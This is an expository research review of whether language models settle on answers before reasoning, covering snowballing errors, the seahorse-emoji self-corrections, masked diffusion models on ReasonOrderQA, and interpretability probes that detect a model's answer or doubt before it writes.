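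Two versions of GPT-4 provide some evidence that fine-tuning affects whether a model answers first. Both wrote from left to right, but only the March version wrote out some reasoning, however superficial, before answering. AI as Normal Technology confirmed an observation by Chen and his co-authors that the June version simply replied yes or no when told to think step by step about whether a number was prime. Fine-tuning is the likely cause of the change, because developers rarely repeat the expensive first stage of training and usually adjust a model's behaviour by fine-tuning, a cheaper later stage.

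### Replies that retract themselves

In 2025, users found that chatbots asked for the seahorse emoji would take back their own wrong answers, which GPT-4 seldom did in the snowballing experiment. A chatbot would say that the emoji exists, print a different one, take it back and try again, sometimes many times. Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has no seahorse. Futurism describes ChatGPT's replies as stammering, and according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, Claude did not do much better than GPT-5.

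In an analysis of the episode, quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, the programmer Theia Vogel discusses the false belief that a seahorse emoji exists. Models may have learned it from the many people who remember one, and may also have inferred it from the many other sea creatures in Unicode.

Before a model writes a token, its network builds a list of numbers that represents what should come next, and a final layer picks the token whose own numbers match best. *Is there a seahorse emoji?* explains that the network in effect combines "seahorse" with "emoji". This works for a horse or a fish, but no token corresponds to a seahorse emoji, so the final layer picks a similar emoji instead. The wrong emoji then becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. Only then can the network compare what it wrote with what the sentence called for, and a likely continuation is some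 form of "oops", as a reader put it in a Hacker News discussion of Vogel's article.

If this account is right, the model corrects itself late because it has no access to the emoji it will produce until it has produced it. This is the clearest case for both forms of the left-to-right explanation, since the model could not check the emoji beforehand or delete it afterwards.

Training may still explain why the model comments on the mistake. A 2025 essay by Maini, listed in Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, uses the emoji to investigate why models without a thinking mode had started "thinking out loud". It links this change to the growth of reasoning text in OpenAI's training data between 2023 and 2025. Chains of thought are full of false starts and second attempts, and a model trained on them could produce the same pattern in its visible replies.

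The contrast with GPT-4 in 2023 fits that explanation. Both generations of models wrote from left to right and could not erase a mistake, but GPT-4 usually defended its error, while the later models retracted theirs. The difference could also arise because some mistakes are easier to notice. A horse in place of a seahorse is obvious, while 13 × 745 = 9677 looks reasonable until the multiplication is checked. Researchers would have to give both generations the same errors to separate these causes.

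Having the right information earlier in the text did not always prevent an error. One Hacker News user asked ChatGPT why language models believe in the seahorse emoji. ChatGPT gave a sensible explanation but ended with a "fun fact" that Unicode does have one, followed by the usual string of failed attempts to produce it. This is a single anecdote, but it shows that an error can come after the explanation as well as before it.

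### The same questions for a reasoning model

Zhang and colleagues expected snowballing on questions where a model states its answer before it reasons, but a reasoning model can reason first. Another Hacker News user reported that the thinking version of GPT-5 spent nearly two minutes on the seahorse question and then correctly said that the emoji does not exist. Any false starts would have been in its hidden reasoning.

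No one appears to have published a rerun of the three question sets on the leading reasoning models of 2026, but the questions should be easy for them. Testing whether a number below 20,000 is prime takes at most 34 trial divisions, by the primes up to 139, and answering a flight question requires following six flights. Both fit easily into an ordinary chain of thought.

The limits of a single pass still matter when a developer turns reasoning off, but current models can do considerably more in that mode than readers might infer from the argument about primes. According to a summary in Gwern's bibliography, Woodruff and colleagues estimated in 2026 that frontier models without a chain of thought solve problems that take people three minutes about half the time. Testing 9677 by hand takes 25 divisions, which would take many people longer than three minutes.

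## The same question with the answer placed first or last

In January 2026, Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test than the snowballing experiment. They took questions with varied answers and had three models of similar size answer each one twice, once after reasoning and once before. An autoregressive model lost most of its accuracy on some tasks when it had to answer first, while a model that can fill in text in any order lost much less. On some visual tasks, though, other researchers found that models did slightly better when they answered first.

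These studies vary the position of the answer but not of the caveat. Some of their prompts leave no room for a caveat, such as one of Yu and colleagues' templates, which allows only the final number in the answer field. The results show when writing before answering improves the answer. That improvement affects how many answers need a caveat, but not where the caveat goes.

### How masked diffusion fills in a text

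Qwen2.5-7B, the first of the three models, is autoregressive. LLaDA-8B is a masked diffusion model trained from scratch. Dream-7B is also a masked diffusion model, but its developers adapted it from the weights (the learned numbers) of an autoregressive model.

A masked diffusion model writes in the following way:

1. The program places a fixed number of blanks, called masks, after the prompt. Yu and colleagues used 256.
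2. The network reads the prompt and the whole row of blanks, and predicts a token for every blank at once.
3. The program keeps the prediction with the highest probability, wherever it stands in the text, and turns the others back into blanks.
4. The network runs again. Its predictions for the remaining blanks can now draw on the kept token, whether that token is to their left or their right.
5. The cycle repeats until no blanks remain. With 256 blanks and 256 steps, the program keeps one token per step.

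The probability that decides the order is the model's confidence at a position:

cⱼ = maxᵥ p(xⱼ = v | text so far)

Here xⱼ is the token at position j, v runs over the vocabulary, and the "text so far" includes kept tokens on both sides.

Suppose a prompt asks for (12 + 30) × 7 and wants the answer on the first line. The model might first fill in the labels "Answer:" and "Reasoning:", which the prompt dictates, then copy the three numbers into the reasoning, then write the sum, 42, and only then put 294 on the first line. The finished reply starts with the answer, even though it was among the last tokens the model filled in.

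In this procedure, the program never turns a kept token back into a blank, so a masked diffusion model of this kind can delay filling in its answer but can't change the answer once its tokens are kept.

### ReasonOrderQA and the timing of the answer

Yu and colleagues built ReasonOrderQA, a set of 1,000 problems, to separate finding information from calculating with it. Each problem has a passage of about 1,000 tokens, mostly filler, with a few sentences that define "secret keys", such as "The secret key X is 42". The model must list the keys, combine them with a formula and give the result. The difficulty depends on which of four formulas is used, and the harder problems also use larger numbers, up to 100.

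For prompts that asked for the answer first, the researchers recorded the step at which LLaDA finished filling in the answer. They then forced the same model to fill its blanks strictly from left to right.

| Level | Formula | Step, left to right | Step, most confident first | Correct answers, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 | 99% |
| D2 | X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 | about 55% |
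| D3 | (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 | about 35% |
| D4 | (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 | 1 of 109 |

When LLaDA generated text from left to right, it reached the answer almost immediately however hard the formula was, because the answer came first. When it could fill in tokens in any order, it didn't fill in the hardest answers until step 203.1 on average. Its average confidence in the answer tokens was about 0.99 for the easiest formulas (D1) and 0.55 for the hardest (D4), so on the hardest ones it filled in other, higher-confidence tokens first.

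LLaDA's late answers were often wrong. It answered latest on D4 and got almost all of it wrong. On D3, the correct answers appeared at around step 30 on average, well before the overall average of 63.1, so the latest answers were mostly wrong. LLaDA's intermediate predictions are better evidence that waiting helps. On D3, the share of correct predictions rose from about 25% at step 20 to about 35% at the end, after the model had found the keys.

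### The accuracy gaps, and what "67" means

On ReasonOrderQA, Qwen answered 91.8% of the problems correctly when it gave its reasoning first and 29.4% when it gave the answer first. LLaDA's accuracy fell from 69.0% to 57.3%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, LLaDA's accuracy was about 55% in either order, while Qwen's was about 23% with the answer first. On Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, LLaDA's accuracy was about 20% in either order, and Qwen's was about 15% with the answer first.

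Yu and colleagues' headline figure for Qwen is 67, but they describe it inconsistently. They call it a relative drop in the abstract but present it in a chart as the gap between two accuracy scores. The difference is considerable, since a fall from 90% to 23% is 67 percentage points but a relative drop of 74%.

Qwen's figure of 67 is almost certainly in percentage points. The paper reports that all of LLaDA's gaps are under 15%, but on ReasonOrderQA this is true only in points, since LLaDA lost 11.7 points, a relative drop of 17.0%. The paper also gives LLaDA's loss on GSM8K as both 2% and a relative drop of 4%, which agree only if the 2% is in points. Qwen's 67 then appears to be its loss on GSM8K, from about 90% to about 23%. The paper gives both of Qwen's scores only for ReasonOrderQA, where it lost 62.4 points, a relative drop of 68.0%.

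Reasoning first also helped LLaDA less, so it had less accuracy to lose by answering first. *Answer First, Reason Later* suggests a possible reason. LLaDA often settles its answer early even when the reasoning comes before it in the text. In that study LLaDA had 512 blanks to fill for each competition problem, and in 73.9% of its responses it fixed the answer before the midpoint of the reasoning. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points when LLaDA could fill only blanks within 16 positions of the leftmost one. LLaDA may therefore have scored similarly in Yu and colleagues' two conditions partly because it filled the blanks in a similar order in both, often settling the answer too early.

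### How much the filling order explains

Yu and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which blank LLaDA fills next. The table shows accuracy on ReasonOrderQA, with Qwen for comparison.

| Which token comes next | Reasoning first | Answer first | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest lead over the second-best token | 74.7% | 60.0% | 14.7 |
| Highest probability | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
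| Least spread-out probabilities | 60.4% | 54.5% | 5.9 |
| Random | 60.1% | 51.1% | 9.0 |
| Left to right | 64.0% | 47.2% | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (autoregressive) | 91.8% | 29.4% | 62.4 |

With the answer first, LLaDA scored about 10 points higher when it filled in its most confident tokens first than when it went from left to right. The model and prompts were the same, so this is a fair estimate of the benefit of the flexible order, and it is much smaller than the contrast with Qwen. Even when LLaDA had to write its answer before its reasoning, it lost only 16.8 points, so most of the difference between the two models must have causes other than the flexible order.

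One of them is Qwen's much higher score with the reasoning first. Another may be the blanks. Yu and colleagues point out that LLaDA still predicts every position at each step when it fills from left to right, so it is not equivalent to an autoregressive model. The network may use the blanks to compute intermediate results within a forward pass, though the experiment does not test this.

*Answer First, Reason Later* tests timing more directly. The researchers turned 640 GSM8K questions into multiple-choice problems and reserved a single blank for the letter of the answer. In one condition, they stopped the model from filling that blank until about halfway through the process. In the other, they delayed a blank in the reasoning for as long, choosing one that the model would otherwise have filled at about the same time as the answer. LLaDA got 90.0% of the questions right when the answer was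 delayed and 87.5% when the reasoning blank was delayed. For Dream, the figures were 69.7% and 55.8%. Delaying the answer itself therefore helped, which supports the left-to-right explanation, but the benefit for LLaDA was small.

### What Dream shows about training

Dream, like LLaDA, can fill in blanks in any order, yet when it had to answer first, its score fell by 46 points on GSM8K, 11 on Math500 and 16 on ReasonOrderQA. Yu and colleagues attribute the losses to Dream's autoregressive origins. On their account, the sensitivity to order that a model acquires in earlier training can persist after its developers remove the restriction that caused it.

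The account is plausible, but one model is weak evidence for it. Dream and LLaDA differ in training data and other details as well as starting weights, and the gap between them on ReasonOrderQA was only about 4 points. *Answer First, Reason Later* also found that Dream's timing depended heavily on the format. In free-form competition maths, Dream settled on its answer 42% of the way through the process and left only about 2% of the reasoning until afterwards. When the format reserved a blank for the answer, Dream filled it less than 1% of the way through. The tasks also differed, but a fixed tendency inherited from autoregressive training would not produce such a large change.

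Dream shows that an architecture can allow a model to answer late without ensuring that it does. If the same is true of caveats, removing the left-to-right restriction would not be enough to move them earlier, because a model could have learned to put them last.

### Where free order stops helping

The advantage depends on the answer being clearly harder to predict than the reasoning. On D2, adding and subtracting three numbers is about as easy for LLaDA as finding them in the passage, so its confidence in the answer is not low enough to delay it. Accuracy levelled off at about 55% after only 20 steps. On D4, the order made no difference because the formula was too hard for the model.

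Longer replies also cause problems. With 64 blanks, LLaDA's predictions identified nearly all the keys for D2 within 4 steps, but with 256 blanks this took 49 steps, and accuracy stopped improving sooner. This limitation matters because hard problems need room for reasoning, but it may not hold at greater lengths. In *Answer First, Reason Later*, keeping LLaDA close to left-to-right order raised its competition maths score by 9.3 points with 256 blanks but by only 0.4 with 1,024, because at the longer length the model no longer wrote most of its reasoning after committing to an answer.

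Free order can also narrow the range of solutions that a model finds. In *The Flexibility Trap*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave LLaDA 1,024 attempts at each problem in a set of programming tasks. The model solved 21.3% of the problems only when filling from left to right, and 0.6% only in free order. With a single attempt at each problem, free order was competitive and often better.

Ni and colleagues trace the difference to words such as "Therefore", "Thus" and "Since". The model is often uncertain about these words because different ones lead the argument in different directions. In free order, it skips them, fills in easier text further on, and returns when the later text has left little choice, so the connecting word has to fit a conclusion that is already in place. This resembles post-hoc rationalization at the scale of a single word, in a model that does not have to write from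 left to right.

### Prompts and formats that ask for the conclusion first

Users and developers often ask for the conclusion first without intending to change how a model reasons. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a case that began as a bug in an interview-coaching product. In the test question, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but models often recommend walking.

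With a ten-line prompt that used the STAR method (situation, task, action, result), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat. Jo put the same method into the product's prompt of more than 60 lines, which also included the instruction to "lead with specifics". The model got 0 of 20 right with one candidate profile in the prompt and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the drop to instructions that made the model conclude before it reasoned.

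In a separate manual test, for example, one reply opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, came to the fact that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving. The "no taking back" explanation predicts this kind of late correction. The reasoning overturned the first answer instead of defending it, so Jo's description of it as post-hoc rationalization seems wrong.

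That reply was not typical of the trials. Jo also counted how often the model recognized, anywhere in its reply, that the car had to be there. It did so in none of 20 replies with the first profile and 7 of 20 with the second. If the prompt had only moved the conclusion to the front, the model should have found the problem more often in the reasoning that followed. The long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate and asked for 30 to 60 words in most answers, which may have cut the reasoning short. Jo did not test these instructions separately, and the study covers one question and one family of models.

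Output formats can prevent reasoning in a similar way. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, gave GPT-4o-mini 100 hard competition problems and varied the form of the reply. The model solved 60% when it could write freely and 51% when it had to reply in valid JSON, a data format with named fields, though that difference could be due to chance. It solved 10% when it had to make a function call, which means replying by filling in the inputs to a program. Models in this mode usually sent only the inputs, with no reasoning before them. When the call was optional, GPT-4o-mini mostly didn't use it and solved 57%.

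Order explains only part of the accuracy lost to output formats. A long JSON template that asked for a step-by-step solution as well as the final answer still reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy to 34%. Fan concludes that formatting and reasoning compete for a model's limited capacity. Letting the model reason freely and then convert the result to JSON recovered about 87% of the lost accuracy. The template barely affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 88.7% with it and 89.3% without it on problems of the same difficulty.

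### Tasks where answering first does no harm

Reasoning first made a system for checking descriptions of images less accurate. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, showed models an image and three plausible statements, exactly one of which was true. Their error index, which for this system equals the share of images it got wrong, fell from 0.092 to 0.050 when the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL answered before explaining instead of after. For the 3-billion-parameter version it fell from 0.142 to 0.082, so the smaller model made fewer errors answering first than the larger one did reasoning first.

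The change was not just noise. The new order altered 39 of the larger model's 500 predictions, correcting 29, making 8 wrong, and replacing one wrong statement with another in 2. Error also fell for two versions of another model, InternVL2, from 0.298 to 0.232 for the smaller and from 0.098 to 0.084 for the larger. When reasoning first, the larger InternVL2 sometimes ran out of space before reaching an answer, but excluding those cases lowered its reasoning-first error only to 0.093.

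Hoque and Hossain had expected this result because a fluent discussion of a false statement can make the statement seem more likely. Whatever the exact cause, the reasoning influenced the answers, more often for the worse. If it had only rationalized answers already chosen, those 39 predictions would not have changed.

*Exploring MLLMs Perception of Network Visualization Principles* (Miller, Wallinger and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller difference in the same direction. Models saw two drawings of the same network of dots and lines and were asked which had less "stress", a measure of how much the distances on the page differ from the distances through the network. In a small side experiment, a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion parameters was slightly more accurate when it answered before giving its reasons.

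Miller and colleagues suggest that the models already reason implicitly before they answer. That is doubtful for this version of Qwen2.5, which is an ordinary instruction-tuned model, not a reasoning model. More simply, the network may be able to compare the drawings in a forward pass, so that describing them in words adds little. In the main experiment, the models' answers were fairly accurate, but the features they mentioned in their explanations matched the drawings only slightly more often than chance. The explanations therefore seem to have contributed little to the choice.

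### Which tasks need reasoning first

Two models from the same family and of about the same size lost 62.4 points on ReasonOrderQA and gained 4.2 on the image task when they answered first. The main difference between the tasks is whether the answer depends on intermediate results. To calculate (X + Y) × Z, a model needs the sum before it can multiply. The image task needs no intermediate result because everything relevant is already in the input, and writing a description first can introduce mistakes that carry over into the answer.

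Difficulty depends on the model as well as the task. LLaDA could add three small numbers in its first few steps but could not do the D4 calculation in 256 steps. In Fan's study, the format made little difference on grade-school problems, where all the models scored at least 87%, but a large difference to the weaker models on competition problems. A stronger model can handle more tasks in a single pass, so putting the answer first should make fewer of its answers worse.

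The car wash question requires little calculation, but it omits the fact that decides the answer. Writing out the user's goal gives the model a chance to include that fact before it makes a recommendation. Many questions that need a caveat are probably similar, since the limits of an answer often depend on something the user left out. This is an inference from one question, and Sadi and colleagues' models often failed to mention missing context even though they could have identified it before answering.

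Answering first is harder to define for computer programs, because the body of a function is both the working and the answer. *Answer First, Reason Later* found no benefit from keeping LLaDA close to left-to-right order on two sets of programming tasks.

None of the models in these comparisons wrote a hidden chain of thought, and Jo ran Claude with thinking turned off. Qwen's 62.4-point loss therefore doesn't show how much a reasoning model would lose, since a reasoning model can calculate before its visible reply begins. The result is more relevant when a developer turns reasoning off or uses a format that leaves the model no room to reason.

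## Whether a model registers its ignorance before it answers

A model that can't reason before replying could still open with a warning if its network could detect from the question alone that its answer was likely to be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism of roughly this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. By default, the network prepares to decline a question, and it answers when it recognizes the subject. This happens before the first word of the reply, but the network can recognize a subject without having the information needed to answer.

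### What an attribution graph shows

Neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because most take part in many unrelated tasks. Lindsey and colleagues therefore used a second network that imitates parts of the model and is easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, calls it the replacement model. It has 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept, such as Texas or a request for a capital city.

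An attribution graph shows how features influenced one another as the model produced a particular token. When Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers tested it by changing that model's activations. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer became "Sacramento".

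The graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts that the researchers tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even in those cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's computation. The replacement model is an imperfect copy, and the method does not explain attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens. The study can therefore show that a mechanism exists for certain prompts, but not how often the model relies on it.

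### Declining by default

Researchers gave Haiku an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Haiku apologized and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. In the graph for the first token of the apology, features related to sport promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. This group appears to be on by default, because features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate it. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen its activation.

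When the question was about the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" and "known answer" features inhibited the "can't answer" group, and the model replied "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features during the Jordan question, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" instead of the answer.

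Unexpectedly, activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Training seems to have taught Haiku to decline, since without the conversational format it continued a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". The ability to recognize names may come from an earlier stage of training. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied versions of Gemma 2 from before and after chat training. In the earlier version, they found a feature that responds to unfamiliar players, films, cities and songs, including an invented Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Strengthening this feature in the smaller chat model made it decline nearly all of 100 questions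 about unknown subjects. They suggest that chat training repurposed an existing signal to make the model decline.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) reports that when asked about little-known people, some models often answered "unknown" while others always wrote a confident-looking biography. Differences in training are a more likely cause of this variation than writing from left to right.

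### Familiar names and unknown facts

When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. In the Karpathy case, several known-entity and known-answer features inhibited the "can't answer" features, though they were less active than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed the known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

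This explains why the model gave no warning. The name was familiar enough to turn off the default, and nothing in the circuit the researchers traced checked whether the model could recall a paper. The model then produced a plausible title for someone in Karpathy's field. Lindsey and colleagues say the mechanism may not reflect a deeper awareness of what the model knows, since the model may only be guessing from how familiar a name is.

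Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found a similar problem on a larger scale. They had two open models complete 12,293 factual sentences, then sorted the wrong answers into two kinds by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A large change meant the error came from something the model associated with the subject, as when it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. If the predictions changed little, the name had hardly affected the answer.

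Existing detection methods separated errors unrelated to the name from correct answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. For errors based on real associations, the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B were between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained to decline did so in 82% of cases of the first kind but only 33% of the second. Errors based on associations made up 1% of LLaMA's answers about the least popular subjects and 14% of those about the most popular, so a warning that depends on familiarity is most likely to fail on subjects many people ask about.

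### Planning a line before writing it

Recognizing a name could trigger a general warning, but a specific caveat would require some idea of what the answer will contain. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku can prepare words well before it writes them. When they gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end of the second line.

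Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a line that ended in "habit", with different words leading up to it. Injecting a feature for "green" produced a line ending in "green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, the model ended the line with the injected word, "rabbit" or "green", 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some plans.

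A model that writes one word at a time can still plan ahead, so it could in principle prepare a caveat before it answers. Changing course mid-sentence may be harder. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which the model began a reply it should have declined and refused only after completing a sentence.

Other models may plan less. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the larger models of three open families. When they replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line instead. Probes may likewise detect doubt at a position where the model does not use it.

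### Predicting success from the question alone

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether a model's activations reveal, before it writes anything, if its answer will be right. They recorded the activations of six open models at the last token of each question, let the models answer, and averaged the activations separately for questions answered correctly (μ₁) and incorrectly (μ₀). The difference between the averages gives a direction, w = μ₁ − μ₀. A new question with activations h then receives the score

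score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖,

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. A higher score means that the activations look more like those that came before correct answers.

The researchers found the direction using trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. They compared it with a classifier that used only a numerical representation of the question's text, and with the percentage each model gave when asked how likely it was to answer correctly. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the six models.

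| Questions | Model's activations | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Grade-school word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

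On factual questions, the activations were better predictors than the models' own estimates. Part of the signal must reflect how hard a question looks, because the text-only classifier did better than the activations on trivia for five of the six models. But it transferred less well to other subjects, which suggests that the activations also contain information about the particular model's abilities.

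Some models wrote "I don't know" even though the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that led to this reply had the lowest scores, below those of questions the models got wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues take this to mean that a model says it doesn't know only when its confidence is very low. But some wrong answers had high scores. Mistral 7B, for example, gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

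The direction failed on word problems, but probes trained on mathematics can do better. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on several models, including the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B. At GPT-OSS-20B's lowest reasoning setting, a simple probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.78. At the highest setting, this fell to 0.64, while the share of problems solved rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at the highest setting, so some of the information may still have been present but harder for the simple probe to read.

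The decline fits the "check afterwards" explanation, since the result depends more on work the model has yet to do. But the probes predicted failures on competition problems better than human difficulty ratings did. The model's activations therefore contained information about its own chances of success beyond the general difficulty of the question, which the strictest form of that explanation would not predict. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports 0.881 for a similar probe on programming tasks, compared with 0.657 for a prediction based on prompt length.

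### Answering a question that has no answer

Some questions need a caveat however much the model knows, because they assume something false. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) gave five open models 500 such questions from Reddit and 500 sound ones. The models' confidence in their answers barely distinguished the two groups, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.58. Directions in the activations at the end of the question reached 0.74 to 0.78, compared with 0.59 for the words of the questions alone.

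Wagner then checked Llama-3.1-8B's responses to 120 questions of each kind. With an ordinary prompt, it explicitly challenged none of the false assumptions. When prompted to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them but also objected to 57% of the sound questions. In one of these objections, it wrongly claimed that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

Wagner next used a probe to decide which questions should receive the extra instruction. The model then challenged 42% of the questions with false assumptions and 14% of the sound ones. The two groups were equal in size, so the share of challenges that were justified rose from about 56% to 75%. The activations evidently contained information that the model did not use well by itself, even when told what to look for.

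Reasoning models can also recognize a problem and answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five of them on mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information, such as a calculation that used an undefined operation. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem could not be solved. The models did so for between 16.9% and 54.2% of the unanswerable problems. Probes distinguished unanswerable from answerable problems more accurately as the reasoning went on, and by the end of the reasoning, before the final answer, most were right over 80% of the time.

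A probe may detect something other than the missing answer. On another set of questions, Wagner's probes scored 0.97 or higher, but the wording alone was enough to score 0.87 because the unanswerable questions covered different topics from the answerable ones. The evidence that models can use such a signal is better. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports that changing activations along an "unanswerable" direction made models decline to answer.

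### Doubt that does not reach the text

A model can also be uncertain without sounding uncertain. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured uncertainty and expressed doubt separately in three open models. Like Liu and Cohan, they estimated uncertainty from the variation among repeated answers. They then had another model rate how much doubt the wording expressed.

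A direction in a model's activations at the last token of the question corresponded to how much doubt the model would express, and strengthening that direction made its wording more doubtful. Expressed doubt correlated only loosely with actual uncertainty. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on trivia questions but 0.05 on questions about subjects of varying popularity.

Ji and colleagues then adjusted the direction so that the model's wording better matched its uncertainty. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama's confidently worded wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3%, and its correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Most of the improvement came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. Only 3.4% of the adjusted answers were wrong but hedged.

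A signal of doubt may therefore be present in these models before the first word even when the reply contains no caveat. The signal may be too weak to affect the reply, or training may not have connected it to the wording. The leading systems of late 2026 are much more capable than the models in these experiments and may connect the signal to the wording better. The results also do not explain why a model that expresses doubt would put it after the answer, because the experiments measured whether doubt appeared, not where.

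## Answers already settled before the explanation begins

A probe can sometimes detect both a model's answer and its doubt about that answer before the model starts writing. Cox and colleagues tested whether the answer could be detected this early in five small instruction-tuned models that reasoned before answering yes-or-no questions. On two of the four tasks, the models' activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted the final answer almost perfectly. Pushing the activations towards the opposite answer often changed both the answer and the argument for it. The study did not count caveats, so any conclusion about them is an inference.

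### Predicting the answer from the prompt

The models were two versions of Gemma 2 and three of Qwen 2.5, with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. They answered questions of four kinds:

- **Anachronisms.** Does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- **Social judgments.** Is an action such as "keeping things clean" appropriate?
- **Sports.** Is a sentence such as "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible?
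- **Logical deduction.** Does a statement fit a few facts about, say, the order of three books on a shelf?

Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers recorded the activations at the final colon, the last token before the model's own text. From 500 questions per task, they found a direction in the same way as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, this time by comparing the average activations for questions that the model went on to answer yes (μ_yes) and no (μ_no):

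w = μ_yes − μ_no

A new question with activations x receives the score

score(x) = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between x and w. A higher score means that the activations point more towards yes. The researchers shuffled which answer was option A and which was option B, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter. The table shows how well it predicted the final answers to 500 other questions, with accuracy averaged over the five models.

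| Task | AUROC of the probe | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Social judgments | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Sports | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models often settle on an answer before they reason, except on tasks where reasoning improves accuracy, such as logical deduction. The results mostly fit this conclusion, with some exceptions. Reasoning helped almost as much on sports questions as on logical deduction, yet the probe scored above 0.9 there for four of the five models. On logical deduction, the larger Gemma gained far more from reasoning than any other model (from 65.4% to 89.6% accuracy), but its answers were also the easiest to predict. An answer can therefore be fairly predictable in advance even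 when reasoning improves accuracy.

The probe may be detecting a general concept rather than something as specific as "my answer is no". The words nearest to the directions in the models' vocabularies mostly named general concepts, such as "impossible" for anachronisms. A model that represents something as impossible has in effect answered the question, but it may not represent its answer separately.

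### Removing the reasoning or changing it

If a model settles on its answer before writing its reasoning, deleting the reasoning should not change the answer. For each model and task, Cox and colleagues took 50 correct replies, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model complete the sentence "So the best answer is:". In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases. In the other two, both on sports questions, the larger Gemma changed 52% of its answers and the smallest Qwen changed 32%.

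As with forced answering, this does not show that the model had the answer beforehand. On logical deduction, the probe predicted the answers relatively poorly, yet removing the reasoning changed no more than 20% of them, so the model may well have worked out the answer after the ellipsis.

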